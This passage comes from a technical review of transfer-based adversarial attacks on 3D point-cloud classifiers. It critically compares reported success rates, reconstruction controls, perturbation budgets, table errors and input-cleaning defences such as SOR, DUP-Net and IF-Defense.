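| DGCNN | 28.1% | 67.3% | 88.6% | 88.7% |
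| PCT | 18.6% | 91.3% | 81.7% | 85.7% |

NoPain's rates range from 53.3% to 75.0% on ShapeNet Part. It produces a cloud in about 0.03 seconds, presumably not counting the one-off computation of the heights, while the older attacks take 6 to 52 seconds.

NoPain uses no surrogate, so it is not strictly a transfer attack. Li and colleagues call the setting "no-box". The attacker needs no gradients or outputs from any classifier, but still needs an autoencoder and shapes similar to the target's training data. Li and colleagues used autoencoders already trained on the same datasets as the classifiers. Without a classifier, the attacker also cannot check whether a particular cloud is likely to work.

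### Generating shapes with diffusion models

A diffusion model turns noise into a shape by removing a little of the noise at each step. Dai and Xiao (2024), in *Transferable 3D Adversarial Shape Completion using Diffusion Models*, use one trained to complete partial objects. Their attack, 3DAdvDiff, keeps 200 points of an object and lets the model fill in the other 1,848 over 1,000 steps. During the last fifth of these steps, it also nudges the 200 most salient points to make the surrogate misclassify the cloud. (The printed update has the opposite sign, which would strengthen the correct label, so this is presumably a slip.)

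3DAdvDiff therefore needs a surrogate's gradients, like an ordinary transfer attack. A stronger version uses three surrogates, PointNet, DGCNN and RPC (labelled PRC in the paper's tables), which leaves five of the paper's eight networks as unseen targets. Both versions can average the gradient over five random subsets of the cloud, each containing about half of the generated points. The table shows average transfer rates for chairs.

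| Version | Surrogates | Unseen targets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PF-Attack | 1 | 7 | 5.5% |
| 3DAdvDiff | 1 | 7 | 19.0% |
| 3DAdvDiff with random subsets | 1 | 7 | 75.5% |
| 3DAdvDiff with three surrogates | 3 | 5 | 65.2% |
| 3DAdvDiff with both | 3 | 5 | 85.2% |

Random subsets alone raise the success rate on DGCNN from 8.7% to 78.6%. Much of the improvement therefore comes from varying the surrogate's input, which does not require a diffusion model. But the same additions help an ordinary gradient attack much less, raising its average success rate on the whole test set from 9.2% to 25.0%, while the full diffusion attack reaches 90.1%. The diffusion model must therefore contribute too, though it may do so by producing unfamiliar shapes.

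The success rates also depend on selection. Dai and Xiao generate 20 views for each partial shape and keep only those that fool the surrogates. This should raise the transfer rate, since a cloud that fools one network is more likely than average to fool another.

*Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead guides the diffusion process with codes from other classes. For example, the model rebuilds a clean chair guided by a different object's code, while a distance penalty keeps it close to the original. On ModelNet40, the resulting point clouds fool PointNet++, CurveNet and PointConv 86% to 87% of the time.

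Zhao and colleagues do not make clear what access their attack needs. They state that it uses no information from the attacked model, but their method section calls for a "query update module" and describes the distance loss as a way to conduct query attacks. That loss contains only distances between clouds and no classifier output. If the formulas are complete, the attack uses no classifier and belongs with NoPain. If it does query the target, its success rates are not comparable with those of transfer attacks.

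### How much of the success comes from the decoder?

A decoder does not restore a point cloud exactly. It smooths away detail and spreads the points differently, so a classifier may mislabel the result even without an attack. The obvious control is to measure each classifier's accuracy on clouds decoded from unaltered encodings.

Lee and colleagues ran this control on ModelNet40, although they meant to test the autoencoder as a defence. They tried a simple decoder and AtlasNet, which builds the surface from deformed patches.

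| Classifier | Original clouds | Rebuilt, simple decoder | Rebuilt, AtlasNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 88.7% | 86.8% | 87.4% |
| PointNet++ | 92.7% | 85.0% | 86.4% |
| DGCNN | 91.0% | 83.7% | 85.6% |

Rebuilding shapes with the simple decoder lowers PointNet's accuracy by about two percentage points and that of PointNet++ and DGCNN by more than seven. A test that uses PointNet as the surrogate and the other two as targets would therefore count many errors caused by the decoder as successful transfer.

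For DGCNN, the drop means that rebuilding alone, with no attack, made it misclassify at least 8% of the clouds it had classified correctly. If the same happened in Tang and colleagues' tests, rebuilding would account for about a third of ShapeAdv's 23.5% transfer rate from PointNet to DGCNN. ShapeAdv's rates in those tests also depend little on the surrogate. Its clouds fool PointMamba 17.4% to 19.1% of the time whichever network they come from, whereas AOF's rates range from 36.5% to 63.3%. One would expect such uniform rates if the decoder caused many of the errors.

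MAT-Adv passes the same control much more convincingly. Tang, Gao and colleagues report that, on ShapeNet Part, four classifiers correctly label 98.6% to 99.1% of the original clouds and 97.6% to 98.6% of the clouds rebuilt from spheres. A loss of about one point at most cannot explain an average transfer rate of 21.6%. However, sorting shapes into 16 categories is easy, and the loss could be larger on ModelNet40.

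Even if a classifier still labels a rebuilt cloud correctly, rebuilding could have moved the cloud closer to the classifier's decision boundary, making it easier to attack. Running the AOF attack on both original and rebuilt clouds would measure this effect.

The control matters most for CoSA, because its largest gain comes from replacing the object's code with a mixture of prototypes. Tang and colleagues report how far the autoencoder moves a clean cloud, but not how classifiers label the reconstructed cloud. The Chamfer distance is 0.00066 for plain reconstruction and 0.00175 for the full attack. If they measured both the same way, reconstruction alone changes the cloud more than a third as much as the full attack does, and more than the entire KNN attack (0.00046). The reconstruction figure apparently describes the ordinary autoencoder, and a mixture of five prototypes would lose more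 detail.

Some of CoSA's other results suggest that lost detail is not the main cause. Raising the number of prototypes from three to five improved transfer, even though five can approximate an object more closely. With more than five, transfer levelled off or fell slightly, which fits either explanation. Replacing the autoencoder with PointFlow, which has a larger Chamfer error, lowered the average transfer rate from 55.5% to 53.1%. Decoding Dα without an attack and testing the four classifiers on the output would be much more informative than these results.

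For NoPain, the control would separate the effect of mixing two codes from that of decoding them, but Li and colleagues do not report accuracy on shapes decoded from unmixed codes. They do show that PointNet makes more errors as the threshold angle increases and the mixed shapes differ more, which is evidence that decoding does not cause all the errors. Still, a 100% success rate on PointNet is remarkable for an attack that receives no feedback from any classifier, and it makes the missing control more important.

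Dai and Xiao measured visual quality by comparing attacked completions with benign completions generated from the same random draws. The benign completions could also have served as a control, but Dai and Xiao do not report how often the classifiers mislabelled them. Zhao and colleagues report no such test either.

An encoding without a decoder network would avoid reconstruction error. In cage-based deformation, a coarse mesh encloses the object, and each point's position is a fixed weighted sum of the mesh's corner positions. If the corners don't move, the clean cloud is reproduced exactly. The attack in *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* disturbs curvature less than the nine others in its comparison. Testing it against CoSA at the same measured distance would help show whether a compact encoding improves transfer when there is no reconstruction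 error.

### Does the altered shape keep its label?

Counting every misclassification as a successful attack makes sense only if the original label still fits the altered shape. None of the papers on MAT-Adv, CoSA, NoPain and the two diffusion attacks reports asking people to label the altered clouds.

CoSA and MAT-Adv at the smaller budget are probably the least likely to change an object's true class, because both limit how much the adversarial shape can differ from the original. CoSA's average Chamfer distance is close to AOF's and about half of CFG's.

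NoPain has no such limit, and Li and colleagues describe its samples as belonging to "mixed categories". The weights are probably close to even, because codes usually have a hundred or more numbers, and in that many dimensions a random noise point is almost as far from the centre of its own region as from the centre of a neighbouring one. The decoded cloud would then be roughly half one shape and half another. If the second shape is a lamp, a classifier that labels a former chair "lamp" has not clearly made a mistake. However, the reported Chamfer distances, mostly between 0.002 and 0.003 on ModelNet40, are similar to AOF's and suggest a much smaller change. An even mix is hard to reconcile with such small distances, and having people label the clouds would help settle the question.

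The attack by Zhao and colleagues deliberately moves each object towards another class. Their Chamfer distance averages squared distances, so the reported 0.017 means that an altered point is typically about 0.13 from the nearest original one. The largest distance is about 0.27. These changes are substantial because they scale objects to a unit cube, and some of the 86% to 87% may no longer look like their original class.

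3DAdvDiff raises a different problem because its sampling can produce "completely different shapes", as Dai and Xiao acknowledge. Only 200 points of the original object remain, and the limit of 0.16 applies to the nudges during generation, not to the distance between the finished cloud and the original. Each completion model learned from a single class (airplanes, chairs or cars), so the result may well be a valid chair, but a different one. A classifier that mislabels this new and perhaps unusual chair has a real weakness, but PF-Attack's 5.5% on chairs measures a different one, which is how often a limited change to an existing chair fools the target.

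## How far can the published transfer rates be compared and trusted?

PF-Attack transfers from PointNet to DGCNN 24.8% of the time, according to He and colleagues. Guo and colleagues ran the same attack between the same two architectures, also on ModelNet40 with a budget of 0.18, and got 38.1%. This 13-point gap is about as large as the lead many new attacks have over older ones.

### One attack, two results

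Chance can't explain the gap, which is more than four times its standard error. He et al. attacked 250 clouds from ten classes, so a rate near 40% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. Guo et al. attacked 1,000 clouds, 25 from each of the 40 classes, which reduces the margin to about 3 points.

The choice of classes may explain some of the difference. The full set of 40 includes objects that are easy to confuse, such as vases and flower pots, and taking 25 examples from each class makes the difficult classes count as much as the easy ones. The two groups also trained their own networks, and 3D-Adv's failure to transfer between two PointNets shows how much a network's trained weights can affect transfer.

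The table compares results for five attacks transferred from PointNet to DGCNN, all with a limit of 0.18. The last column comes from 3DTAB, Guo and colleagues' benchmark.

| Attack | Earlier rate | Source of earlier rate | 3DTAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 6.0% | Hamdi and colleagues | 18.4% |
| GeoA3 | 7.2% | He and colleagues | 26.8% |
| AdvPC | 22.4% | Hamdi and colleagues | 19.7% |
| PF-Attack | 24.8% | He and colleagues | 38.1% |
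| AOF | 29.4% | Tang and colleagues | 41.9% |

No fixed correction would convert one column into the other, because KNN's rate triples while AdvPC's falls slightly. AdvPC also beats GeoA3 by 15 points in the earlier results but loses to it by 7 on 3DTAB. GeoA3 fooled PointNet itself only 85.7% of the time on 3DTAB, compared with 100% in the test by He and colleagues, so the two groups probably ran the attack with different settings.

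Results can also vary within a single paper. He and colleagues list PF-Attack's transfer rate from PointNet to the multi-scale PointNet++ as 49.6% in their main table and 43.59% in an ablation with the same settings. Their other five pairs of repeated figures differ by 1 to 3 points. PF-Attack starts from random noise and draws random splits, so some variation is normal. A lead of two or three points from one run is therefore weak evidence that an attack is better.

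### Which clouds count as successes?

Tang, Gao and colleagues, who designed MAT-Adv, count only clouds that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. Hamdi and colleagues count every cloud. If a classifier mislabels a share e of the clean clouds, and an attack fools it on a share r of the rest, the second method gives

e + (1 − e) · r

assuming that the clouds it already got wrong stay wrong. With r at 20%, a classifier with 6.3% clean error would score 25.0%, and one with 31.8% clean error would score 45.4%. The first error rate is that of the DGCNN that Hamdi and colleagues attacked, and the second is PointNet's on the hardest version of ScanObjectNN. An attack that did nothing would score 6.3% on the first and 31.8% on the second. KNN's 6.0% on DGCNN is therefore no evidence of any transfer at all.

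He and colleagues define the rate over all the clouds attacked, but their percentages don't fit a total of 250. In the ablation, 43.59% is 102 out of 234, and 25.64% is 60 out of 234. The two figures are for different targets, so the missing 16 clouds can't be ones that the target had mislabelled. He and colleagues may have dropped the clouds that failed to fool PointNet, the surrogate. The remaining 234 are 93.6% of 250, which is close to the success rates on PointNet measured by Tang and colleagues (94.0%) and Guo and colleagues (93.5%). Dropping the failures would also explain why He and colleagues report 100% success on PointNet, and why their total varies from 234 to 238 between versions of the attack.

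Dropping clouds has a small effect on PF-Attack's rate. Its 24.8% on DGCNN would be 58 of 234 clouds. Over all 250, the rate would lie between 23.2% and 29.6%, depending on how many of the dropped clouds fooled DGCNN. But the same table gives AdvPC's rate over all 250, so the two rates are calculated over different sets of clouds.

Pang and colleagues also seem to mix two counting rules. For older networks, they report a transfer rate of 6.8% to 10.4% for 3D-Adv from PointNet, close to the networks' ordinary error. For newer networks, they report 0% to 1.8% for 3D-Adv, lower than expected if the count included clouds that those networks mislabel without any attack.

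The way successes are counted doesn't explain the gap in PF-Attack's results either. On 3DTAB, HiT-ADV fools DGCNN only 4.7% of the time, which is below DGCNN's usual error of about 8%, so Guo and colleagues probably exclude clouds that the target already mislabels. Including them would most likely raise their 38.1% for PF-Attack further.

Papers can compute the same summary score differently. Hamdi et al. proposed averaging transfer rates over all pairs of networks and over perturbation limits from 0 to 0.75, which gives AdvPC 24.9%. Pang et al. and He et al. say they follow this "transferability score", but they compute a separate average for each limit, which gives AdvPC 30.8% at 0.18.

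### The permitted budget and the budget spent

A limit of ε = 0.18 permits different movements in different attacks. AdvPC applies the limit to each coordinate separately, so a point can move by up to 0.31, while PF-Attack and CFG limit the total distance a point moves to 0.18 and allow movement only along the surface normal.

Attacks also differ in how much of the allowed perturbation they use. AdvPC looks for a smaller perturbation once it has succeeded, and Guo and colleagues measured it using only 0.06 of the allowed 0.18. PF-Attack has no such step and uses 0.16.

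Tang and colleagues report a second measure, the Euclidean distance between the original and altered clouds, which is 0.024 for AdvPC. This is probably the typical movement of one point, because the distance for the whole cloud can't be smaller than the largest movement of any single point, which was 0.06 on 3DTAB. The table lists the typical movement, the largest movement and the transfer rate. All the attacks use PointNet as the surrogate, and the rates are averages over DGCNN, PCT and PointMamba at a limit of 0.18.

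| Attack | Largest movement (3DTAB) | Typical movement per point | Average transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv | – | 0.003 | 2.5% |
| KNN | 0.17 | 0.014 | 6.2% |
| AdvPC | 0.06 | 0.024 | 22.6% |
| AOF | 0.09 | 0.042 | 30.5% |
| PF-Attack | 0.16 | 0.070 | 28.8% |
| CFG | – | 0.093 | 40.2% |
| CoSA | – | 0.068 | 55.5% |

Excluding CoSA, the attacks rank in almost the same order by transfer rate as by how far they typically move points, with only AOF and PF-Attack changing places. The usual ranking by transfer rate may therefore reflect how much each attack changes the cloud, although the correlation doesn't prove that distance causes transfer, and earlier ablations showed that direction matters too. CoSA is the exception because it moves points about as far as PF-Attack but transfers nearly twice as often.

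The largest movement is a much worse guide. KNN moves at least one point almost to the limit but barely moves the rest.

Tang and colleagues compared CoSA with eight other attacks in 2026 but left out OPS, which averages gradients over many random transformations. For attacks made on PointNet, the CoSA and OPS papers have only one target in common, DGCNN. With a perturbation limit of 0.18, CoSA fools DGCNN 55.1% of the time and OPS 97.1%. OPS drops to 50.0% when the limit is 0.06.

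These numbers don't show which attack is better. OPS can use nearly all of its budget at every point, so at a limit of 0.18 the typical point could move by up to 0.31, more than four times as far as with CoSA. Even at a limit of 0.06, the typical point could move by 0.10, further than CoSA's 0.068. The actual movement may be smaller, but Guo and colleagues report only the largest movement. The two papers also used different clouds and different trained networks, and PF-Attack's results show that such differences can change the transfer rate by 13 points. A fair test would run both attacks on the same DGCNN and plot the transfer rate against the measured distance.

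### Is 0.18 a small change?

One way to judge the budget is to compare it with the gap between neighbouring points. A sphere of radius 1 has a surface area of 4π, or about 12.57. If 1,024 points share that area equally, each has 12.57 / 1,024 ≈ 0.0123, which is the area of a square with sides of

√0.0123 ≈ 0.11

Points spread evenly over the sphere lie about 0.11 apart. In a random sample, some points fall close together by chance, so the average distance to the nearest neighbour is half that, about 0.055. Most simple objects also have less surface area than the sphere around them, which brings the points closer together. On a cube whose corners touch the sphere, evenly spread points lie 0.088 apart.

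The smaller of the two usual budgets, 0.18, is therefore about 1.6 times the spacing between points, and the larger, 0.45, is about four times. A point can move past its neighbours and, on a thin part such as a wing or a tabletop, come out on the other side. A chair one metre tall needs a sphere with a radius of at least half a metre, so 0.18 corresponds to at least 9 centimetres, and 0.06, about half the spacing, corresponds to at least 3 centimetres. Most attacks in the table above keep the typical movement below the spacing, but the budget does not require this.

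All of this assumes that the objects were scaled to fit a sphere of radius 1, as has been usual since PointNet. The set-up sections of the AdvPC, PF-Attack, CFG and CoSA papers give the number of points but not the scale, and Guo and colleagues say only that they used a preprocessed version of ModelNet40. If anyone instead scaled objects to a cube with sides of 1, as Zhao and colleagues did for their diffusion attack, the objects would be roughly half as large, and the same budget would be roughly twice as large relative to them.

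Researchers disagree about whether people would notice such changes. Hamdi and colleagues describe adversarial perturbations in general as imperceptible. Liu and Hu write that ordinary point-by-point attacks produce deformed shapes and stray points that people easily perceive, and Dai and Xiao call the results unrealistic. None of the papers on AdvPC, PF-Attack, CFG, CoSA and OPS reports showing altered clouds to people, so it remains unclear whether they would notice a change of 0.18. That probably depends on how the object is displayed, because changes are harder to see in a loose cloud of dots than on a rendered surface.

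Guo and colleagues equate 0.06 with 16/255, a common limit on how much an image attack may change a pixel's colour value. The two numbers are nearly equal, but colour values run from 0 to 1 on this scale and coordinates from −1 to 1, so the same fraction of the full range would be about 0.125 for a coordinate. Neither comparison shows what a viewer would notice, because moving a point isn't much like changing a pixel's colour.

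### Why do rates rise on scanned objects?

Transfer rates are usually higher on ScanObjectNN than on ModelNet40, and Pang and colleagues and Tang, Gao and colleagues both attribute this mainly to weaker classifiers. Results for the KNN attack support this explanation, because nothing in its method suits scanned objects in particular. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, switching from ModelNet40 to ScanObjectNN raises its transfer rate from PointNet from 6.0% to 49.3% on DGCNN, from 6.9% to 54.4% on PCT and from 5.6% to 45.2% on PointMamba. On DGCNN, it is far behind AdvPC and PF-Attack on ModelNet40 but overtakes both on ScanObjectNN.

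3D-Adv stays at or below 9.0% on the same three targets, so the rise is more likely due to narrow margins than to mislabelled clean clouds.

Classifiers' lower accuracy on scans explains only part of the difference in transfer rates, because it doesn't make them equally vulnerable to every kind of perturbation. PointNet loses more accuracy on scans than DGCNN does, but not all attacks from DGCNN to PointNet transfer better on scans. AdvPC's rate falls from 19.6% to 18.5% and AOF's from 20.7% to 17.5%, while PF-Attack's rises from 21.3% to 52.8%. ShapeAdv transfers slightly worse on scans from every surrogate.

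Comparisons between papers are also difficult because ScanObjectNN has several versions. Nampoothiry and colleagues state that they used the hardest. Tang and colleagues list 14,298 clouds, so they must have used one of the versions with several crops of each object. Pang and colleagues give only an approximate total of 15,000. PointNet's accuracy differs by 11 percentage points between the cleanest and the hardest version, so the choice of version could easily change an attack's apparent strength.

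### Repeated figures and table errors

Many of the published transfer rates that seem to agree come from the same experiment. The results for 3D-Adv, KNN and AdvPC in He et al. were copied from Hamdi et al., and Pang et al. then copied them from He et al., along with the results for PF-Attack. Both groups acknowledge this in their captions. Copying saves time and avoids the risk of running another group's attack badly. But it also means that a new attack and its baselines are tested on different trained networks, and that matching results in these papers don't count as replication.

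Some of the results that Tang and colleagues report match earlier ones suspiciously well, though none are labelled as copied. Their transfer rates from PointNet to DGCNN and PCT are 24.8% and 23.4% for PF-Attack and 39.3% and 30.4% for CFG, exactly as in the paper by Pang and colleagues. The success rates on PointNet itself don't match, at 94.0% and 90.4% against 100% for both. Some running times also match, with PF-Attack taking 18.0 seconds per cloud and KNN 9.6, the same as the 0.3 and 0.16 minutes that He and colleagues reported three years earlier.

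Independent runs on different machines are unlikely to agree so closely, so Tang and colleagues probably reused these results. If so, CoSA's 16-point lead over CFG on DGCNN comes from attacks on two different copies of DGCNN. The lead may well be real, but its size is uncertain. The two papers do report different CFG results on ScanObjectNN, where CFG's transfer rate from PointNet to DGCNN is 58.3% in one and 51.5% in the other.

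Rerunning a baseline can also make a comparison unreliable. Tang, Gao and colleagues tested PF-Attack on ShapeNet Part, where it fooled PointNet, its own surrogate, only 51.25% of the time. An attack that fails on about half the clouds despite full access to the network is probably not performing as well as it can, so PF-Attack's low transfer rates in that comparison are weak evidence that MAT-Adv is better.

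Some tables contain errors. Guo and colleagues' tests of defences list the same success rates for AOF under DUP-Net as under IF-Defense for all nine classifiers, to the tenth of a point. The numbers fit IF-Defense much better. Under DUP-Net, every other attack fools the first version of Point Transformer at least 81% of the time, but AOF's listed rate is 26.0%. The DUP-Net row is most likely a copying mistake, so AOF's true rates under that defence are unknown.

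A larger error affects the defence results for MAT-Adv. On ShapeNet Part, Tang, Gao and colleagues list identical figures for DGCNN and PointConv in 30 places, covering six attacks, each without a defence and under four defences. Only the column for adversarial training differs. The main table shows that the repeated figures belong to DGCNN. It reports that PF-Attack succeeds on 71.99% of clouds for DGCNN and 90.36% for PointConv, and the repeated figure is 71.99%. PointConv's results in those 30 places are therefore unreliable.

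Papers may also report distances in different units. Nampoothiry and colleagues report a Chamfer distance of 0.0024 for Topo-ADV and 0.32 for CFG, which would make Topo-ADV's changes more than a hundred times smaller. They took the 0.32 from Pang and colleagues, but Tang and colleagues measured CFG's distance as 0.0036. The 0.32 may be in hundredths, which would make it 0.0032 and Topo-ADV's distance only a quarter smaller.

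Smaller slips are easy to find. For example, He and colleagues tested splitting the perturbation into more parts and labelled the results as transfer to the multi-scale PointNet++. But the figures for a split into two parts, 61.5% and 64.8%, match their main results for the single-scale version.

These errors don't overturn the broad finding that attacks designed for transfer beat the earliest ones, but they make it unwise to rely on a single table entry or a small difference between two attacks.

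### Printed and rescanned objects

The success rates discussed so far were measured on files of coordinates. To fool a classifier that uses a real sensor, an attacker would have to build a surface through the altered points, manufacture the object and have the sensor scan it. The scan would generally sample different points on that surface from the ones the attacker chose.

In the best-known test of this kind, by Tsai and colleagues, PointNet++ still misclassified seven of ten printed objects. With only ten objects, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. The test was also white-box, so it shows that an adversarial shape can still work after it is manufactured, but not that it can also fool a network it wasn't designed to attack.

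Resampling is probably a greater obstacle than printing precision. Random resampling cut the success rate of Tsai and colleagues' untargeted attack on cars to 18.1%. On a model 20 centimetres across, a movement of 0.18 is 1.8 centimetres, which any printer can reproduce.

Transfer would add a second source of loss. The tests of AdvPC, PF-Attack, CFG, CoSA and OPS all use digital clouds. ε-ISO, a 2022 attack intended for physical objects, may come closest to a physical transfer test. Wizwand's online leaderboard, *Transfer-based Adversarial Attack on 3D Point Cloud Victim*, lists two rates for its transfer to PointNet, 55.4% and 32.9%, compared with 12.4% and 9.4% for GeoA3. The leaderboard doesn't mention printing or scanning, so these rates are probably for digital clouds too. Experiments on scanned datasets such as ScanObjectNN don't test physical transfer, because researchers alter the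 clouds after the scan.

### 3DTAB and a minimum protocol

Guo and colleagues built 3DTAB (3D Transfer Attack Benchmark) because they knew of no public benchmark for point clouds. Ji (2023) had already released code for testing attacks and defences with *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*, so less was missing than they suggest, mainly a benchmark for transfer.

3DTAB runs different attacks on the same 1,000 ModelNet40 clouds and tests them on nine classifiers: PointNet, DGCNN, PointConv, PointCNN, CurveNet, Point-PN, RSCNN and two versions of Point Transformer. Besides OPS, the published comparison covers KNN, GeoA3, HiT-ADV, AdvPC, AOF and PF-Attack, each with the settings from its own paper. Reporting the largest movement alongside the success rate improves on earlier practice.

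The published results use only one surrogate, PointNet, and one dataset, ModelNet40. The comparison leaves out CFG, MAT-Adv and CoSA, and it doesn't report the classifiers' errors on clean point clouds or the variation between runs. The team that ran the comparison also designed one of the attacks, which is common in this field but gives the team more reason to tune its own attack than the others.

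A trustworthy comparison would need at least the following:

1. **Clean error.** Researchers should report how often each target mislabels the unaltered clouds and calculate the transfer rate only over clouds it labelled correctly. For attacks that use a decoder, the clean test should include clouds that the decoder has rebuilt without an attack.
2. **Spent budget.** Each rate needs the typical and largest movement beside it, with the formulas and the scale of the objects. It would be better still to run every attack at several strengths and compare transfer rates at equal measured distances. Random movements of the same size would show how much of the damage needs no attack at all.
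3. **Several surrogates.** Results from PointNet alone can mislead. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, KNN reaches DGCNN only 6.0% of the time from PointNet, well behind AdvPC's 22.4%. From PCT it reaches 31.6% and AdvPC only 18.3%.
4. **Repeated runs.** Researchers should repeat the attack with new random starts and with networks trained again from different weights, then report the spread. All the attacks should face the same trained networks and the same clouds.

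The computing time is manageable. At 18 seconds per cloud, the longest time Tang and colleagues list, one run over 1,000 clouds takes five hours. Five runs on each of four surrogates would take about 100 hours on one graphics card, plus the time to retrain the networks.

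## Do defences that clean the input stop transferred attacks?

In the transfer tests described so far, the target classified each cloud as it arrived. The target's owner could instead clean the cloud first by deleting, moving or rebuilding points. Cleaning needs no change to the classifier and defeats most early attacks, even on the model the attacker had full access to. The evidence on transferred clouds is much less clear, partly because cleaning also makes classifiers mislabel some unaltered clouds.

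### How the defences work

**Simple random sampling (SRS)** deletes points at random, usually 500 of the 1,024. It is no more likely to delete a displaced point than any other, so an attack that relies on ten displaced points keeps about five of them. SRS works when the attack needs most of its displaced points to fool the classifier.

**Statistical outlier removal (SOR)** deletes points that lie unusually far from their neighbours. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *DUP-Net*, borrowed it from software for tidying up 3D scans. For each point i, SOR computes dᵢ, the average distance to the k nearest points, and keeps the point only if

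dᵢ < d̄ + α·σ

where d̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these averages over the whole cloud. Zhou and colleagues use k = 2 and α = 1.1.

Suppose d̄ is 0.05 and σ is 0.02, so the cut-off is 0.072. A point on a flat surface has its two nearest neighbours at distances of 0.04 and 0.06, which average 0.05. If an attack lifts the point 0.10 off the surface, the distances become √(0.04² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.108 and √(0.06² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.117. SOR deletes the point because their average, 0.112, is above the cut-off. But if the attack also lifts the two neighbours by 0.10, the distances don't change and SOR keeps the point. SOR therefore does little against attacks that bend a whole region. It also deletes points from clean clouds, about 14% of them if the averages follow a normal distribution.

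**DUP-Net** applies SOR and then uses a network called PU-Net to fill gaps in the surface with new points, typically doubling the total to 2,048. Most of the recovered accuracy comes from SOR. PointNet's accuracy on clouds that Zhou and colleagues altered with 3D-Adv was 23.9% with PU-Net alone, 81.4% with SOR alone and 84.5% with both.

**IF-Defense**, from Wu, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *IF-Defense*, tries to recover the original surface. It uses a network that has learned from clean shapes to estimate whether any given position in space lies inside the object. The defence then works as follows:

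1. Run SOR, encode the remaining points, and let the network estimate the surface.
2. Move every point towards that surface. At the same time, push points away from their five nearest neighbours so that they spread out evenly.
3. Repeat step 2 for 200 iterations and classify the result.

Wu and colleagues move the existing points because sampling new ones from the estimated surface can lose thin parts. In one example, the estimated surface of a chair had no legs, and PointNet classified the new cloud as a monitor. In the final method, the surface term has almost no effect on points in a leg that the estimated surface lacks, so those points stay roughly where they were and the leg is preserved.

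**Diffusion-based purification** adds noise to drown out the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. Sun, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *PointDP*, compute

noisy cloud = √a · (attacked cloud) + √(1 − a) · (random noise)

With a = 0.99, for example, a coordinate of 0.50 becomes 0.4975 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. PointDP adds noise for only 10 of the 200 steps in the process, because more noise would also destroy the shape. An encoder guides the noise removal with a code for the object, but it computes this code from the attacked cloud, so the attack can influence the repair.

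*Ada3Diff* (2022) adapts the amount of noise to how distorted each cloud looks, instead of using a fixed number of steps. *PCLD* (Gülşen and Cengiz, 2024) also applies diffusion after each layer of the classifier. *PWAVEP* (2026) picks out suspicious points using spectral graph wavelets, which analyse a cloud at several scales.

### Defended surrogate or defended target?

Most tests of these defences put the cleaning step in front of the same model that the attacker used to make the clouds, so they test whether a white-box attack survives cleaning, with no transfer involved. Wu and colleagues, for example, attacked PointNet and then cleaned the clouds before PointNet classified them. Its accuracy on AdvPC's clouds rose from 0% to 49.0% with SRS, 75.5% with SOR, 77.6% with DUP-Net and 80.7% with IF-Defense, compared with 88.4% on unattacked clouds with no defence.

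The defence results for CFG seem to be of this kind too, although Pang and colleagues present them as a test of transferability. They name PointNet as the source and give no target. Tang and colleagues report almost the same figures for 3D-Adv in rows where PointNet is explicitly both surrogate and target:

| 3D-Adv's success rate, ModelNet40 | SRS, ε = 0.18 | SOR, ε = 0.18 | SRS, ε = 0.45 | SOR, ε = 0.45 |
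|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, target not named | 26.4% | 17.2% | 1.0% | 17.2% |
| Tang and colleagues, PointNet to PointNet | 26.6% | 17.5% | 1.6% | 17.2% |
| Tang and colleagues, PointNet to DGCNN | 11.9% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.4% |

Both PointNet rows also show the same odd drop under SRS at the larger budget, so CFG's 79.2% under SRS and 62.9% under SOR are almost certainly success rates on a defended PointNet. On a defended DGCNN, Tang and colleagues report CFG success rates of 44.2% and 41.1%.

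A defence's effect on the surrogate is a poor guide to its effect on other models. In tests by Tang and colleagues, SOR cuts CoSA's success on PointNet from 97.7% to 42.3%, but leaves its transfer rate to DGCNN unchanged. Perhaps SOR mainly removes the parts of the perturbation that are specific to PointNet.

### Conflicting results on defended targets

In the MAT-Adv paper, cleaning the input works well. Tang, Gao and colleagues attacked PointNet on ShapeNet Part with a budget of 0.45 and tested the resulting clouds on PointNet++. MAT-Adv's transfer rate was 54.1% without a defence, 34.2% with SRS, 17.9% with DUP-Net, 17.7% with SOR and 12.5% with IF-Defense. In the CoSA paper, however, SOR and DUP-Net hardly change CoSA's 55.1% transfer rate from PointNet to DGCNN on ModelNet40.

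Those figures describe different attacks on different targets, but the results still conflict when the attack and target are the same. The next table gives transfer rates from PointNet to DGCNN. The 3DTAB figures come from Guo and colleagues, but the table omits their rate for AOF under DUP-Net because it is doubtful.

| Attack and experiment | No defence | SOR | DUP-Net | IF-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
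| AOF, MAT-Adv paper (ShapeNet Part, ε = 0.45) | 24.0% | 6.2% | 23.5% | 2.9% |
| AOF, CoSA paper (ModelNet40, ε = 0.18) | 29.4% | 36.1% | 35.6% | – |
| AOF, 3DTAB (ModelNet40, ε = 0.18) | 41.9% | – | – | 30.7% |
| PF-Attack, MAT-Adv paper | 23.2% | 6.7% | 23.3% | 4.2% |
| PF-Attack, CoSA paper | 24.8% | 25.5% | 21.7% | – |
| PF-Attack, 3DTAB | 38.1% | – | 75.0% | 36.3% |

SOR cuts AOF's success rate by about three quarters in one experiment but seems to help the attack in another. DUP-Net ranges from slightly useful to very harmful.

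### Errors that the defence adds

Cleaning a cloud changes it, and the classifier may never have seen clouds like the result. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *APC*, measured accuracy on cleaned clouds that nobody had attacked:

| Defence | PointNet, ModelNet40 | PointNet++, ModelNet40 | DGCNN, ModelNet40 | PointNet, ScanObjectNN | DGCNN, ScanObjectNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 89.1% | 90.1% | 80.4% | 87.4% |
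| SRS | 86.1% | 87.4% | 79.3% | 78.3% | 76.4% |
| SOR | 86.3% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 79.7% | 86.7% |
| DUP-Net | 85.5% | 88.0% | 54.2% | 79.1% | 77.2% |
| IF-Defense | 84.8% | 86.8% | 86.9% | 43.3% | 53.2% |

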